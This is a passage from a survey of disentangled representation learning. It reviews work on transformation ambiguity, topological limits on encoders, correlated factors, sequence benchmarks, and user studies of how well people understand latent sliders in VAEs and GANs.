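Two transformations can be ambiguous even if the model has plenty of capacity for both. Hashimoto, Duchi and Liang (2017), in *Unsupervised Transformation Learning via Convex Relaxations*, studied this problem with a method that learns transformations directly, without a VAE. It pairs each image x with its nearest neighbour x′ in the dataset and looks for K matrices that explain the differences:

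x′ − x ≈ t₁A₁x + t₂A₂x + … + t_K A_K x

Each matrix A represents one transformation, and the strengths t vary from pair to pair. On MNIST, the method found transformations that changed stroke thickness and the size of the loops in digits such as 0 and 9. On CelebA, it found one that changed the degree of a smile.

If A₁ turns a digit slightly and A₂ thickens its strokes slightly, then three units of A₁ and one of A₂ produce exactly the same change as two units of A₁ + A₂ and one of A₁ − A₂. Any other strengths convert the same way, so A₁ and A₂ generate the same local changes as their sum and difference. The number of possible mixtures grows with more transformations, because any invertible recombination of the K matrices fits equally well.

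Hashimoto and colleagues therefore added a condition, defining transformations as disentangled if their strengths are uncorrelated across the data and have equal variance. For example, an image's sharpness should be uncorrelated with its lighting.

This condition rules out many mixtures, but not the sum and difference. Their strengths are (t₁ + t₂)/2 and (t₁ − t₂)/2, and their covariance is a quarter of the difference between the variances of t₁ and t₂. The condition requires those variances to be equal, so the covariance is zero.

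The full method also requires the transformations to have uncorrelated effects on the images. If turning and thickening meet this requirement, their sum and difference meet it only when both transformations change the images by the same amount, so the ambiguity remains only in that case. A VAE similarly can't distinguish between axes of equal strength.

More transformations also require more data. Hashimoto and colleagues state that it is enough to sample a number of image pairs proportional to K²d to approximate each transformation, where K is the number of transformations and d is the number of values in an image. Going from two transformations to ten therefore multiplies this number of pairs by 25. Each pair combines the effects of all K transformations, and no weighting of the pairs isolates one exactly. Their proof relies on the effects of the other K − 1 transformations nearly cancelling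 over many pairs.

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and the weights in its proof depend on the true strengths, which the method has to estimate. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of pairs, though fewer might be enough. It sets no maximum for K.

### Images that look the same after a transformation

A different problem can arise with a single transformation if the dataset contains many shapes. *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) considers codes with two parts, one that depends only on the transformation and one that depends only on the shape.

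Their simplest example uses three-pixel images, which can shift sideways and wrap around at the edge. An image with one bright pixel has three versions, so the part of the code for position needs three values. Every other image must use the same three values, since otherwise this part would also reveal which image it was. But shifting an all-black image doesn't change it, so the encoder receives the same input each time and can return only one value, but the definition requires three.

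A blank image has no position to encode, and the same problem affects real shapes. If an equilateral triangle with a tiny dent in one corner is turned by 120 degrees, the dent moves to a different corner and the image is otherwise unchanged. The two images are almost identical, but their angles differ by 120 degrees. If the code represents the angle as a point on a circle of radius 1, the two points are 1.73 apart. Making the dent smaller brings the images closer together but leaves the codes just as far apart. The encoder therefore has to be discontinuous, whereas neural networks normally compute continuous functions.

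Bouchacourt and colleagues proved that no continuous encoder can separate a finite group of transformations in this way for all possible images, if it also keeps enough information to reconstruct them. For the ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees, the argument goes as follows:

1. An image with no symmetry looks different at each of the ten angles, so the angle part of the code needs ten separate values.
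2. Every other image has to use the same ten values, because the angle part may not contain information about the shape.
3. Over all possible images, the angle part therefore takes only ten values.
4. Any image can fade gradually into any other through a series of blends. A continuous encoder can't jump between separate values along the way, so it would have to give all images the same value, which contradicts the first step.

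The theorem covers every possible array of pixel values, including blends and random static. A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of these, and a continuous encoder may still separate a transformation on that fraction. A dataset used with LSBD-VAE, for instance, showed a single arrow, which looks different at every angle. The theorem therefore limits the variety of images for which one transformation can be separated perfectly, not the number of transformations that can be separated for one suitable object.

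### From one digit to ten

Bouchacourt and colleagues trained a VAE, a β-VAE and the VAE with a rising capacity target on rotated MNIST digits. When the dataset contained only 4s at ten evenly spaced angles, each model had a latent axis whose traversal mostly rotated the digit. None of the models had such an axis when the dataset contained all ten digits, even though the researchers selected the traversal that looked most like a rotation.

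They also checked whether the models had merely encoded rotation along a few directions tilted relative to the code's axes. They measured how the code varied as a digit turned, and used PCA to count the directions this variation occupied. It occupied more than a few, so realigning two or three axes would not have solved the problem.

A supervised model also had difficulty. It received pairs of images and the angle between them, multiplied the first two numbers of the code by the rotation matrix for that angle, and left the other numbers unchanged. The decoder then had to draw the rotated image. This worked for only some MNIST digits. The researchers also made 2,000 shapes, each made of five random points joined by straight lines, and showed each one at ten angles. For many of these, the model drew a different, stereotyped shape instead of rotating the one it had received.

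Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model, trained for longer on more examples, might succeed. TARGET-VAE's results on all ten digits show that good approximations are possible when the designer builds rotation into the model. But an ordinary VAE's success on one kind of object is weak evidence that it would succeed on several.

### Operators that act on the whole code

To fix this, Bouchacourt and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that each transformation have its own part of the code. Their model has one operator per transformation, and each operator may change every number in the code. They call the model disentangled if each operator produces its own transformation and the encoder is equivariant.

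Their main example is the shift operator. For a transformation that returns to its starting point after K steps, they divide the code into blocks of K numbers. One step moves every number one place along its block, and the last number goes to the front. With K = 4, a block (a, b, c, d) becomes (d, a, b, c), and four steps restore the original order.

This arrangement can handle symmetric images. A blank image can have blocks such as (a, a, a, a), which stay the same when shifted. For turns in steps of 60 degrees, an equilateral triangle can have blocks like (a, b, a, b, a, b), which stay the same after two steps, or 120 degrees. A small dent in the triangle changes these numbers slightly, so the encoder's output doesn't have to jump.

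Rotating one pair of numbers isn't enough for a linear encoder to represent turning an image. An invertible linear encoder can't change the trace of a transformation's matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). Turning an image moves almost every pixel, so the trace of its matrix is close to zero, and the shift operator's trace is exactly zero. An operator that rotates two numbers of a 784-number code by 36 degrees and leaves the other 782 unchanged has a trace of 782 + 2 cos 36°, or about 783.6, so no such encoder can make it correspond to turning the image.

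An autoencoder with a linear encoder learned to rotate the 2,000 shapes when it used the shift operator, but failed with the operator that rotated only two numbers. A version that didn't receive the angles between the paired images worked almost as well, with a mean squared error of 0.001 for rotations and about 0.01 for shifts, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

The researchers also applied several operators in sequence, with a linear layer between them. One model handled five horizontal and five vertical positions, and another added four rotations, for 100 combinations. Rotating and shifting an image can give a different result depending on which is done first, so under the symmetry-based definition the two could not each have a separate part of the code.

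The method needs pairs of transformed images and works only for transformations that cycle through a finite number of steps, and its codes were about as long as the images themselves. Bouchacourt and colleagues leave open how to extend it to local deformations, scenes in which separate objects move, and objects that hide parts of themselves as they rotate in three dimensions.

It also loses readable axes. Rotation moves numbers along every block, so no axis represents the angle, and changing one number in a block generally doesn't turn the image. A user can apply the operator to turn a shape by 36 degrees, but traversing a single latent axis would not reveal what the operator does. The model may therefore have separate controls for its transformations even though a person can't inspect its code one number at a time.

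*DualContrast* (Uddin and Xu, 2024) divides the code into one part for an object's content and another for all its transformations. Uddin and Xu argue that models with preset transformations can't separate changes that have no simple formula, such as a protein's change of shape, and that these changes may end up in the content code. Their VAE learns partly from pairs of rotated images, and they report that its transformation code also captured some changes of viewpoint and handwriting style. But the two-part code is enough only if the user doesn't need to know which transformation occurred.

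### Correlated factors

Factors in real data can be correlated. For example, tall people usually have longer feet than short people. The number of pairs that may be correlated grows with the number of factors, from 10 pairs for five factors to 190 for twenty.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that separating correlated factors can make a VAE fit its data less well. Suppose a VAE encodes height and foot length on separate axes. Its prior treats the axes as independent, so it generates tall people with small feet more often than they occur in the data. Under the theorem's assumptions, a model with such a prior can match the data exactly only if its code mixes the correlated factors.

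The loss in fit from separating correlated factors is easy to calculate in a simple case. If two factors are Gaussian, have a correlation of 0.8 and can be read exactly from each image, the best separated model has an average log-likelihood 0.51 nats below that of the best mixed model. This difference equals the total correlation in the earlier example with two axes. When the factors are independent, by contrast, the impossibility theorem shows that separated and mixed codes can fit equally well.

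Träuble and colleagues tested the effect with 4,260 models. For the unsupervised part, they used the same six methods as Locatello's group and introduced a correlation between one pair of factors at a time. They controlled its strength with a spread σ, measured relative to the range of the factors. A larger σ gives a weaker correlation, and at σ = 0.2 the values of the two factors stay close to a line.

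The table shows how strongly the models mixed the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets. Higher scores mean more mixing.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
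| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes but much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, where the correlated pair's score is only 0.04 higher even at the strongest correlation. Träuble and colleagues nonetheless describe the score as substantially higher on all three datasets. One possible reason for the small gap on dSprites is that models already have trouble with orientation there, so the correlation has less separation to reduce.

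On 3D Shapes, models trained with a strong correlation between size and viewing angle typically had one axis that changed both together, as in the data, and another that changed them in opposite directions, essentially a sum and a difference. Of 180 models, the one with the best DCI score still had such a pair of axes. Standard scores calculated over all factors did not reveal the problem.

Despite its mixed axes, this model could reconstruct large objects at viewing angles that never occurred with large objects in training, and it placed their codes where an extension of the existing pattern would put them. The codes therefore contained information about both size and viewing angle, but changing one axis at a time would make the object grow and turn together.

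A few labels can correct much of the mixing after training. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict the true size and viewing angle from the two mixed axes. With 100 labels, the mixing score at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell to 0.15. The correction failed when the mixture involved more than two axes or when a factor had no natural order.

They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor, using the method that averages the axes a pair appears to share. These models separated the factors much better, often with perfect DCI scores, however strong the correlation was. The pairs always followed the correlation, so a correlated factor usually changed very little within a pair, but even these small changes were enough for the models to separate the factors.

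### The number of factors in recent benchmarks

Recent tests still use few factors. In 2026, LBM-VAE was tested on the six factors of 3D Shapes, and bfVAE on artificial tables with four and six factors. Chen and colleagues found more in celebrity faces, 15 attributes, but they identified them by eye.

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for sequences such as videos and sound recordings. Earlier work mostly separated static properties, such as a person's identity, from dynamic ones, such as facial expression. The benchmark tests whether models can also separate the individual factors within each group. Its six scored datasets have five or six factors each.

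The researchers compared six models, including sequence versions of the VAE and the β-VAE. They also developed a model, SSM-SKD, which uses a matrix fitted to each sequence to describe the change from one moment to the next. One component of its code stays constant over time, and training encourages the coordinates of this component to represent different static factors. The overall score is the average of up to ten measures, each between 0 and 1.

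| Dataset | Factors | VAE | β-VAE | SSM-SKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animated characters (Sprites) | 5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 3D Shapes, changing size and angle | 6 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| dSprites, fixed position | 6 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| dSprites, moving position | 6 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Synthesised melodies | 6 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Air quality in Beijing | 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

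SSM-SKD had the highest score on five datasets and tied for the highest on air quality. The number of factors explains little of the difference between datasets, since SSM-SKD scored highest on a dataset with six factors and lowest on one with five. This comparison is rough because some measures apply only to video, and the air quality score uses three of the ten measures.

Some of the air quality factors also depend on each other. The factors are monitoring station, year, month, day and season, and the researchers assigned the season from the date. A model that represents season on its own axis therefore repeats information that the month already contains, and a sequence cannot change from summer to winter without changing month.

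Barami and colleagues also trained SSM-SKD on VoxCeleb, a collection of real videos of people speaking. They labelled 11 factors in these videos, including hair colour, lighting, glasses and age group, with the help of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. In the examples they show, the reconstructed faces were blurred. When they swapped the part of the code for a person's sex, the change was partly visible, but sex remained mixed with other properties, such as the background. They report similar limitations in all the existing methods, most of which build on VAEs, and attribute them mainly to the trade-off between separation and reconstruction.

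## What people understood in user studies

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test whether people can understand the axes, something none of the separation scores measures. They knew of no earlier work that had compared these scores with human understanding.

### The slider task

For each question, the program picks two codes at random and decodes one into the target picture and the other into the user's starting picture. The user has a slider for every continuous axis, and moving a slider immediately changes the starting picture. The screen also shows the percentage agreement between the two pictures. The question ends when the agreement reaches a threshold, and the user may skip it after trying for 30 seconds (45 seconds for MNIST).

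For dSprites, the agreement between pictures x and x′ is

1 − Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Σ (|xᵢ| + |x′ᵢ|)

where i runs over the pixels, and the threshold is 90 per cent. Suppose that the target is a white square 20 pixels wide and the user's square is 2 pixels too far to the right. The pictures differ in 80 pixels and contain 800 white pixels between them, so the agreement is exactly 90 per cent. With an error of 3 pixels it is 85 per cent, and the user has to keep going. Size, shape and angle must also be nearly right.

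Ross and colleagues expected people who understood the axes to know which slider to move, in which direction and how far, and so to solve more questions. Their main measure was the completion rate, the proportion of questions that users solved rather than skipped. They also recorded how the error fell over time and asked users to rate the difficulty from 1 to 7.

They ran four studies:

- Three graduate students tried out the tasks on dSprites and on a set of artificial curves, and described their thoughts as they worked.
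- Ninety crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, worked with the same two datasets. Thirty of them used the sliders, 15 on each dataset, and the other 60 did a guessing task with static pictures.
- Ten students thought aloud while using three MNIST models each. Five of them had models with five continuous axes and five had models with ten.
- A further 105 crowd workers each used one of seven MNIST models, with 15 workers per model.

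### Shapes and curves

The curves, called Sinelines, are sums of a straight line and a sine wave that vary in slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For this dataset and dSprites, Ross and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder, a plain VAE and a "ground-truth" model with one control per factor. The ground-truth model for the curves was the formula that generated them. For dSprites, it was a decoder trained on the true factor values, because the original drawing program was not available. All the models had five axes. Each worker used all three models for a dataset in random order and answered five questions with each. The table shows the results alongside two separation scores. DCI disentanglement is high when each axis carries one factor, and MIG is high when each factor sits on one axis.

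| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Completion rate | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

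On both datasets, the models rank in the same order by completion rate as by the two scores. This is the most direct evidence that separation scores are related to human understanding, but it comes from only three models per dataset, two of which the researchers chose as extremes.

The differences in MIG and completion rate match less well in size. On dSprites, moving from the autoencoder to the VAE raised MIG by only 0.06 but the completion rate by 0.36. Moving from the VAE to the ground truth raised MIG by 0.91 and the completion rate by 0.24. Workers solved more than three times as many questions with the VAE as with the autoencoder, so MIG alone would understate the VAE's advantage.

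DCI also doesn't capture everything that makes a model easy to understand. The two VAEs have the same DCI score, but workers found the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE nearly as easy as the ground truth. The pilot suggests that the difference came from what the sliders did. A student using the Sinelines VAE soon found one slider for slope and another for height. A student using the dSprites VAE noticed that two sliders were "moving the object in the diagonal way", and found this confusing. Like some of Hristov's models, this VAE had tilted position axes, and their non-linear effect made it harder to work out how far to move each slider. With the ground-truth model, the same student had named all five sliders correctly during the first question.

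Workers skipped a quarter of the dSprites questions even with that model, whose axes correspond exactly to the factors. The completion rate must therefore also depend on other things, such as patience and how precisely a person can set five sliders.

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests. Some differences will look significant by chance among so many tests, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 435 and required a p-value below 0.00011. On both datasets, only the difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the ground truth meets this threshold. The p-values for the difference between the autoencoder and the VAE are 0.0009 on dSprites and 0.002 on Sinelines. These would be convincing if the researchers had planned only one comparison, and the strict threshold makes it easy to miss real differences. But the best-supported result is that people do better with the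 true factors than with an entangled code, which provides little evidence about VAEs.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST has no ground-truth model, so Ross and colleagues used it to compare training methods. They included the β-TCVAE, which puts extra weight on total correlation, and InfoGAN, which is not a VAE. They also trained a partly supervised β-TCVAE using each digit's label. Its users could choose the digit with buttons and adjust the remaining axes with sliders. The reconstruction errors in the table are for images not used in training.

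| Model | Continuous axes | Completion rate | Difficulty (1 to 7) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 | 20.7 |

InfoGAN, with five axes, had a completion rate of 0.51. The plain VAE's advantage over the autoencoder almost disappeared on this dataset, and workers rated the VAE slightly harder. The β-TCVAE did better than both. Ross and colleagues concluded that methods known to improve separation on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data.

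The best model's results weakly support this conclusion. The researchers gave it the digit labels, so they had specified its most useful control themselves, and it had one more control than the β-TCVAE without labels. All ten think-aloud participants commented on being able to choose the number. The model's success shows that people benefit from a control for digit identity, but not that a VAE can learn such a control without labels.

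The fairest test of unsupervised separation therefore compares the β-TCVAE with the plain VAE and the autoencoder. A t-test based on the published averages and standard deviations gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.015 for the two differences in completion rate, both far above the significance threshold of 0.00011. Even the difference between the autoencoder and the labelled model misses the threshold for completion rate (p = 0.0006), but not for error over time. On that measure, the β-TCVAE was no better than the autoencoder on average because a few of its users did extremely badly, but Ross and colleagues found that its median was better. The evidence favours the β-TCVAE, but another group would have to repeat the experiment with more people to establish the size of the benefit.

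### Workers left out of the results

The MNIST results include only workers who solved at least one of their seven questions. Ross and colleagues introduced this rule because some workers never noticed the buttons in the InfoGAN and labelled models, and some gave up on the hardest models. They needed 156 workers to fill the 105 places.

The rule excluded far more workers for some models than for others. It kept 88 per cent of the workers who used the labelled model with ten axes, but only 42 per cent of those who used the autoencoder with ten axes. If the excluded workers all solved nothing, including them would lower the labelled model's completion rate from 0.71 to about 0.62 and the autoencoder's from 0.35 to about 0.15. The exclusions therefore probably made the difference between these two models look smaller than it was. The published rates also cover only people who managed the task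 at least once, so they overstate how well an average worker could use the models.

For the sliders on dSprites and Sinelines, the researchers kept everyone who finished, because participants had to solve the practice questions to continue. They needed 115 workers to fill the 90 places in the study of those two datasets.

### What users called the axes

During the MNIST sessions, users could type a name beside each control. These names are more direct evidence of understanding than completion rates, because a user can solve a question by luck but needs some idea of what an axis does to name it. The names below are from the five students who used models with five axes.

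- **Autoencoder:** four of the five axes received one name each, and the fifth received none. One student typed "791" for an axis, presumably because it moved between those digits.
- **β-TCVAE:** every axis received at least two names, but they often disagreed. Students called the same axis "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0".
- **β-TCVAE with digit labels:** four students gave the buttons a name such as "digit" or "number". All five named one slider, and their names all referred to rotation or skew. Other sliders were less clear, and the names for one ranged from "up" to "paint white".

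Many of the names people gave to axes of the β-TCVAE without labels describe a change of digit instead of a transformation. For example, two students independently called the same axis "6-7" and "7-6?". They agreed about what the axis did in the pictures they saw, but the name would not help them predict its effect on a 4. So an axis can be easy to name even when it mixes digit identity with writing style.

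The experimenters themselves judged which names agreed, and five people are too few for a reliable measure of agreement. But the names fit the students' other comments. The students using five axes gave the labelled model an average of 3.6 out of 5 and the autoencoder 1.4 when asked whether they understood what many of the dimensions meant, though nobody claimed to understand the labelled model completely.

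With ten axes, the labelled model's rating for understanding fell to 2.4, while its completion rate among the crowd workers barely changed. The ratings came from a different group of people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that users can complete the task about as often even when they understand the axes less well.

Having ten axes may have done so little harm to the completion rate because only about six of the sliders mattered. In the students' notes, remarks about four of the labelled model's ten sliders included "nothing", "no" or "little". The β-TCVAE's penalty had made these axes nearly useless, as happens when an axis collapses. The autoencoder has no such penalty, and when its axes increased from five to ten, the median number of questions solved fell from three out of seven to one, the minimum for inclusion. The comparison therefore does not show that people can manage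 ten working controls if the model separates them well.

### Searching without understanding

Users who understood the controls usually set each one once, in turn. Those who did not understand them moved one slider until the agreement percentage stopped rising, then went on to the next, and often repeated the whole round several times. One student found this less mentally demanding than trying to understand the model, and thought they could hold a conversation while doing it.

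An objection to the whole experiment is that everyone may have used this strategy, and some models may have been easier only because they could draw fewer kinds of picture. The targets come from the model itself, so a model that draws every digit in a similar, average style produces targets that resemble one another. A user moving sliders at random would come close to the target more often with such a model.

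Ross and colleagues acknowledged that differences in the variety of pictures each model can draw may have contributed to the results. They used reconstruction error as a rough guide to this variety, where lower error indicates more variety. The MNIST model trained with labels has a lower error than the β-TCVAE trained without them, so its users had more possibilities to search, yet they solved more questions. The ground-truth model for Sinelines has no error and still had the highest completion rate. The researchers argued that whether people can understand the range of possible pictures matters more than the size of that range.

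Both counterexamples involve a model that was given information about the factors. Among the unsupervised MNIST autoencoders and VAEs, the completion rate rises with the error, with rates of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.62 for errors of 15.5, 16.2 and 25.4. The same is true of dSprites, where the errors of the autoencoder, VAE and ground-truth model are 6.5, 8.1 and 8.9. The objection therefore still applies to the comparison between the β-TCVAE and the plain VAE. Running a program that only moves sliders towards higher agreement could show how much of the difference remains without any understanding.

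Other evidence makes it unlikely that users were only searching. Their performance improved most consistently over successive questions with the ground-truth and labelled models, as expected if they were learning what the controls did. With the autoencoders, it sometimes got worse. Different people also chose similar names for the same axes, which required noticing what those axes changed.

The agreement percentage caused a further problem on MNIST, where the threshold was 75 per cent. The percentage was the number of pixels that were white in both pictures, divided by the number that were white in either. If a vertical stroke 3 pixels wide is 1 pixel too far to the side, it overlaps the correct stroke in two of the four columns they cover, and the agreement is only 50 per cent. Eight of the ten students said the percentage did not match their own sense of how similar two digits looked. Students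 may therefore have skipped some questions because the measure of similarity was unhelpful, rather than because they understood the axes poorly.

### Guessing an axis from static pictures

Ross and colleagues also tested whether latent traversals and other static pictures could reveal which models people understand. They showed workers a picture and asked whether its value on one latent axis was low, medium or high. Half of the workers saw traversals to help them answer, and the others saw "exemplars", groups of eight pictures with low, medium and high values on the axis. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

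| Proportion of correct answers | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, exemplars | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| dSprites, traversals | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Sinelines, exemplars | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and workers felt about equally confident with every model. With exemplars, the entangled autoencoder appeared easier to understand on Sinelines than the formula that generated the data.

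The students in the pilot said they could answer without understanding what the axes meant, by finding the example that most resembled the picture in the question and giving the same answer. One student formed hypotheses about the axes but found them irrelevant to the decision. The Sinelines autoencoder happened to make this matching easy because its examples of high values looked much alike, as did its examples of low values.

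Some of the true factors, however, were very hard to match. The clearest case is rotation in dSprites, for which close to a third of answers were correct. The low values were angles just above 0 degrees and the high values were just below 360 degrees, which look nearly the same. The medium values were close to 180 degrees, where a square and an ellipse also look almost as they do at 0, and only the heart is clearly upside down. Someone who recognised upside-down hearts as medium but could not see slight tilts would be right two-thirds of the time for hearts and one-third for the other shapes, or 44 per cent overall.

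The question, rather than the axis itself, made rotation difficult. A person moving the slider sees the shape turn, and the student who used the ground-truth sliders recognised rotation at once. Phase in Sinelines is hard to judge from a still picture for the same reason as rotation, because both return to their starting point. Frequency is hard to judge because changing it hardly alters the curve when the wave's amplitude is small.

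The layout of the images also affected how well workers did. They had trouble with traversals of horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images ran, but answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly. Ross and colleagues suggest showing spatial changes over time instead, for example with a slider.

Whether someone can read a value from static pictures is therefore a poor measure of whether they understand the model. The results are also a reason for caution about papers that present a row of pictures as proof of interpretability.

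### More sliders and better previews

The largest of these studies, *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), asked 138 people to use sliders to match faces generated by StyleGAN2. This is a different kind of model, a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The training is not designed to give each latent axis a separate meaning. Each slider controlled one of the leading directions found by applying PCA to the model's latent space.

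Every participant worked with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders. They used both ordinary sliders and "filmstrip" sliders, which show five small previews of the face at different settings. A filmstrip is in effect a latent traversal from the current picture, and moving one slider updates the previews on all the others. Dang and colleagues left out the agreement percentage because participants in the earlier study had sometimes relied on it and ignored what the sliders did.

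More sliders made the task significantly harder and led to more actions, and ten could already be challenging. Some of this is unavoidable, because each slider adds another value to find, even for a user who understands what it does. The filmstrip previews helped people act in a more goal-directed way, but Dang and colleagues found no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate. The previews were also not always enough for users to understand what a slider controlled, and better ones would not help much if the slider changed several things at once.

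Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the directions as well as the display in *LatentGandr*. Their program divides the latent space into neighbourhoods of similar pictures and applies PCA separately in each. The user chooses a neighbourhood from an overview, then explores it with grids of images, each covering two directions. Fifteen university students used both this program and the filmstrip sliders, recreating six pictures of wild animals with each. Both interfaces offered eight dimensions.

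The students were about equally accurate with the two programs, but needed more actions and more time with LatentGandr. The paper nevertheless concludes that LatentGandr outperforms methods like GANSlider, which its geometric tests support but its user study does not. In the geometric tests, the local directions fitted the model's codes more closely than global ones did, but this evidently did not make the controls easier to use.

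The students' comments are more informative about separation than the measurements are. Students found the overview useful for choosing a starting point and the sliders better for fine adjustments. They found both interfaces somewhat opaque, and some asked for labels. They understood sliders less well when one slider affected several features or when several sliders had overlapping effects. These complaints fit the idea that separated axes are easier to use, but neither study tested it, because neither compared an entangled model with a disentangled one.

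### An interactive VAE and a static map

People can also use a VAE to learn about another model. In *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026), 16 computer scientists studied image classifiers with two interfaces. One was a static map made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together but cannot turn a new point on the map into an image. The other used a β-VAE trained on the classifier's data. With it, participants could select any point on the map, see the decoded image and the classifier's prediction, and morph one image into another with a slider.

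Each participant used both interfaces, one with MNIST and the other with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The VAE helped most when participants had to work out how to change an image so that the classifier would assign it to another class. On this task, they scored an average of 90 per cent with the VAE and 63 per cent with the static map. The difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level, but Vanbrabant and colleagues warned that the study was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. Significant results from such small studies often overstate the true effect.

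When participants had to find the boundary between two classes, their scores did not differ significantly between the interfaces. Those who used the static map second were more confident in the answers they gave with it, apparently because t-SNE draws clearer clusters. Vanbrabant and colleagues point out that such clusters can make people overconfident.

The VAE could also mislead people. In one task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they would trust the classifier there. One region contained no real data, but the VAE could still generate images there, and the classifier often labelled them with high confidence. Nine of the 16 participants ranked this empty region higher with the VAE than with the static map. Five of them moved it above a region with real but ambiguous images, and four above a region where all the real images belonged to one class. Smoothly changing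 images can give people confidence in predictions that no data supports. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend clearly marking generated images and showing how far each is from the nearest real one.

The study compares an interactive display with a static one, so it does not show whether disentanglement helped. For Fashion-MNIST, the VAE had 16 latent axes, which the interface reduced to a two-dimensional map using PCA. Participants explored directions on this map and never controlled the individual axes that β-VAE training is meant to separate.

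The "Identikit Game" of Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo, described in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI*, is a closer successor to the original slider task. Players turn one image into another by moving along the axes of a β-VAE, with previews of each possible step. To limit the choices, the program ranks the axes by how much the image changes as each axis goes from −3 to 3, and it can show only the highest-ranked ones. The demonstrations include medical images such as blood cells. Metta and colleagues proposed using players' performance to choose the number of latent axes, but they had not yet tested the game with users. They planned a test that would include medical professionals.

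## What a readable axis does and does not explain about a model

Calling a latent axis readable can mean that people agree on a name for it, that it has the same meaning for every image, or that it explains how the model produces its outputs. Each claim needs its own evidence. In the slider study, for example, two students agreed on a name for an axis, but the name fitted only some digits. Even knowing that an axis always controls size doesn't explain how the decoder turns the axis's value into an image.

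### Names and human concepts

*Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* calls a representation interpretable if a person can predict how a change in the data would alter the code, and how a change in the code would alter the data. It argues that disentanglement helps interpretability in vision and hearing because people already divide what they see and hear into independent causes. In other domains, disentanglement and interpretability can conflict. The best and most independent axis for predicting share prices might combine public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase. Three separate axes would be easier to understand, but they might describe price variation less accurately.

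The thesis also describes imaginary videos in which every pixel changes hue in proportion to the number of characters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled code would follow this rule exactly, yet most people would find a table of English names and colour changes easier to read. Because both examples are hypothetical, they show that independent factors need not be human concepts, but not how often the two differ in real data.

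*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) turns this point into a formal theory. In its model, a machine and a person receive the same images. The machine encodes them on its axes, while the person describes them with familiar concepts, which may differ from the factors that produced the images. Most people can't identify the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, for example, but they can see that it is red. The concepts also depend on the person, so an axis is readable only to particular people. An explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which would only confuse a patient.

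To define when a name fits, Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which the person has one knob for each concept and a display of the machine's axes. The person turns the "size" knob, sees which axis moves, and calls that axis "size". This is a latent traversal in reverse. Names transfer reliably if two conditions hold:

1. Each axis depends on only one concept, so turning the other knobs leaves it unchanged.
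2. As the concept's value rises, the average value of the axis either always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement if the noise terms are independent. Disentanglement alone is therefore not enough, because it doesn't limit how complicated the relation between a concept and its axis can be.

Suppose that an axis encodes the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest, as 3, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 4. No other factor affects this axis, and no other axis encodes size. Size then gets a perfect mutual information gap (MIG), because each code identifies exactly one size. But a person who steadily increases the size sees the code jump up and down, and could not guess what a higher value means. The correlation between size and code is only 0.49, so scores based on correlation would reveal this problem, which MIG does not detect.

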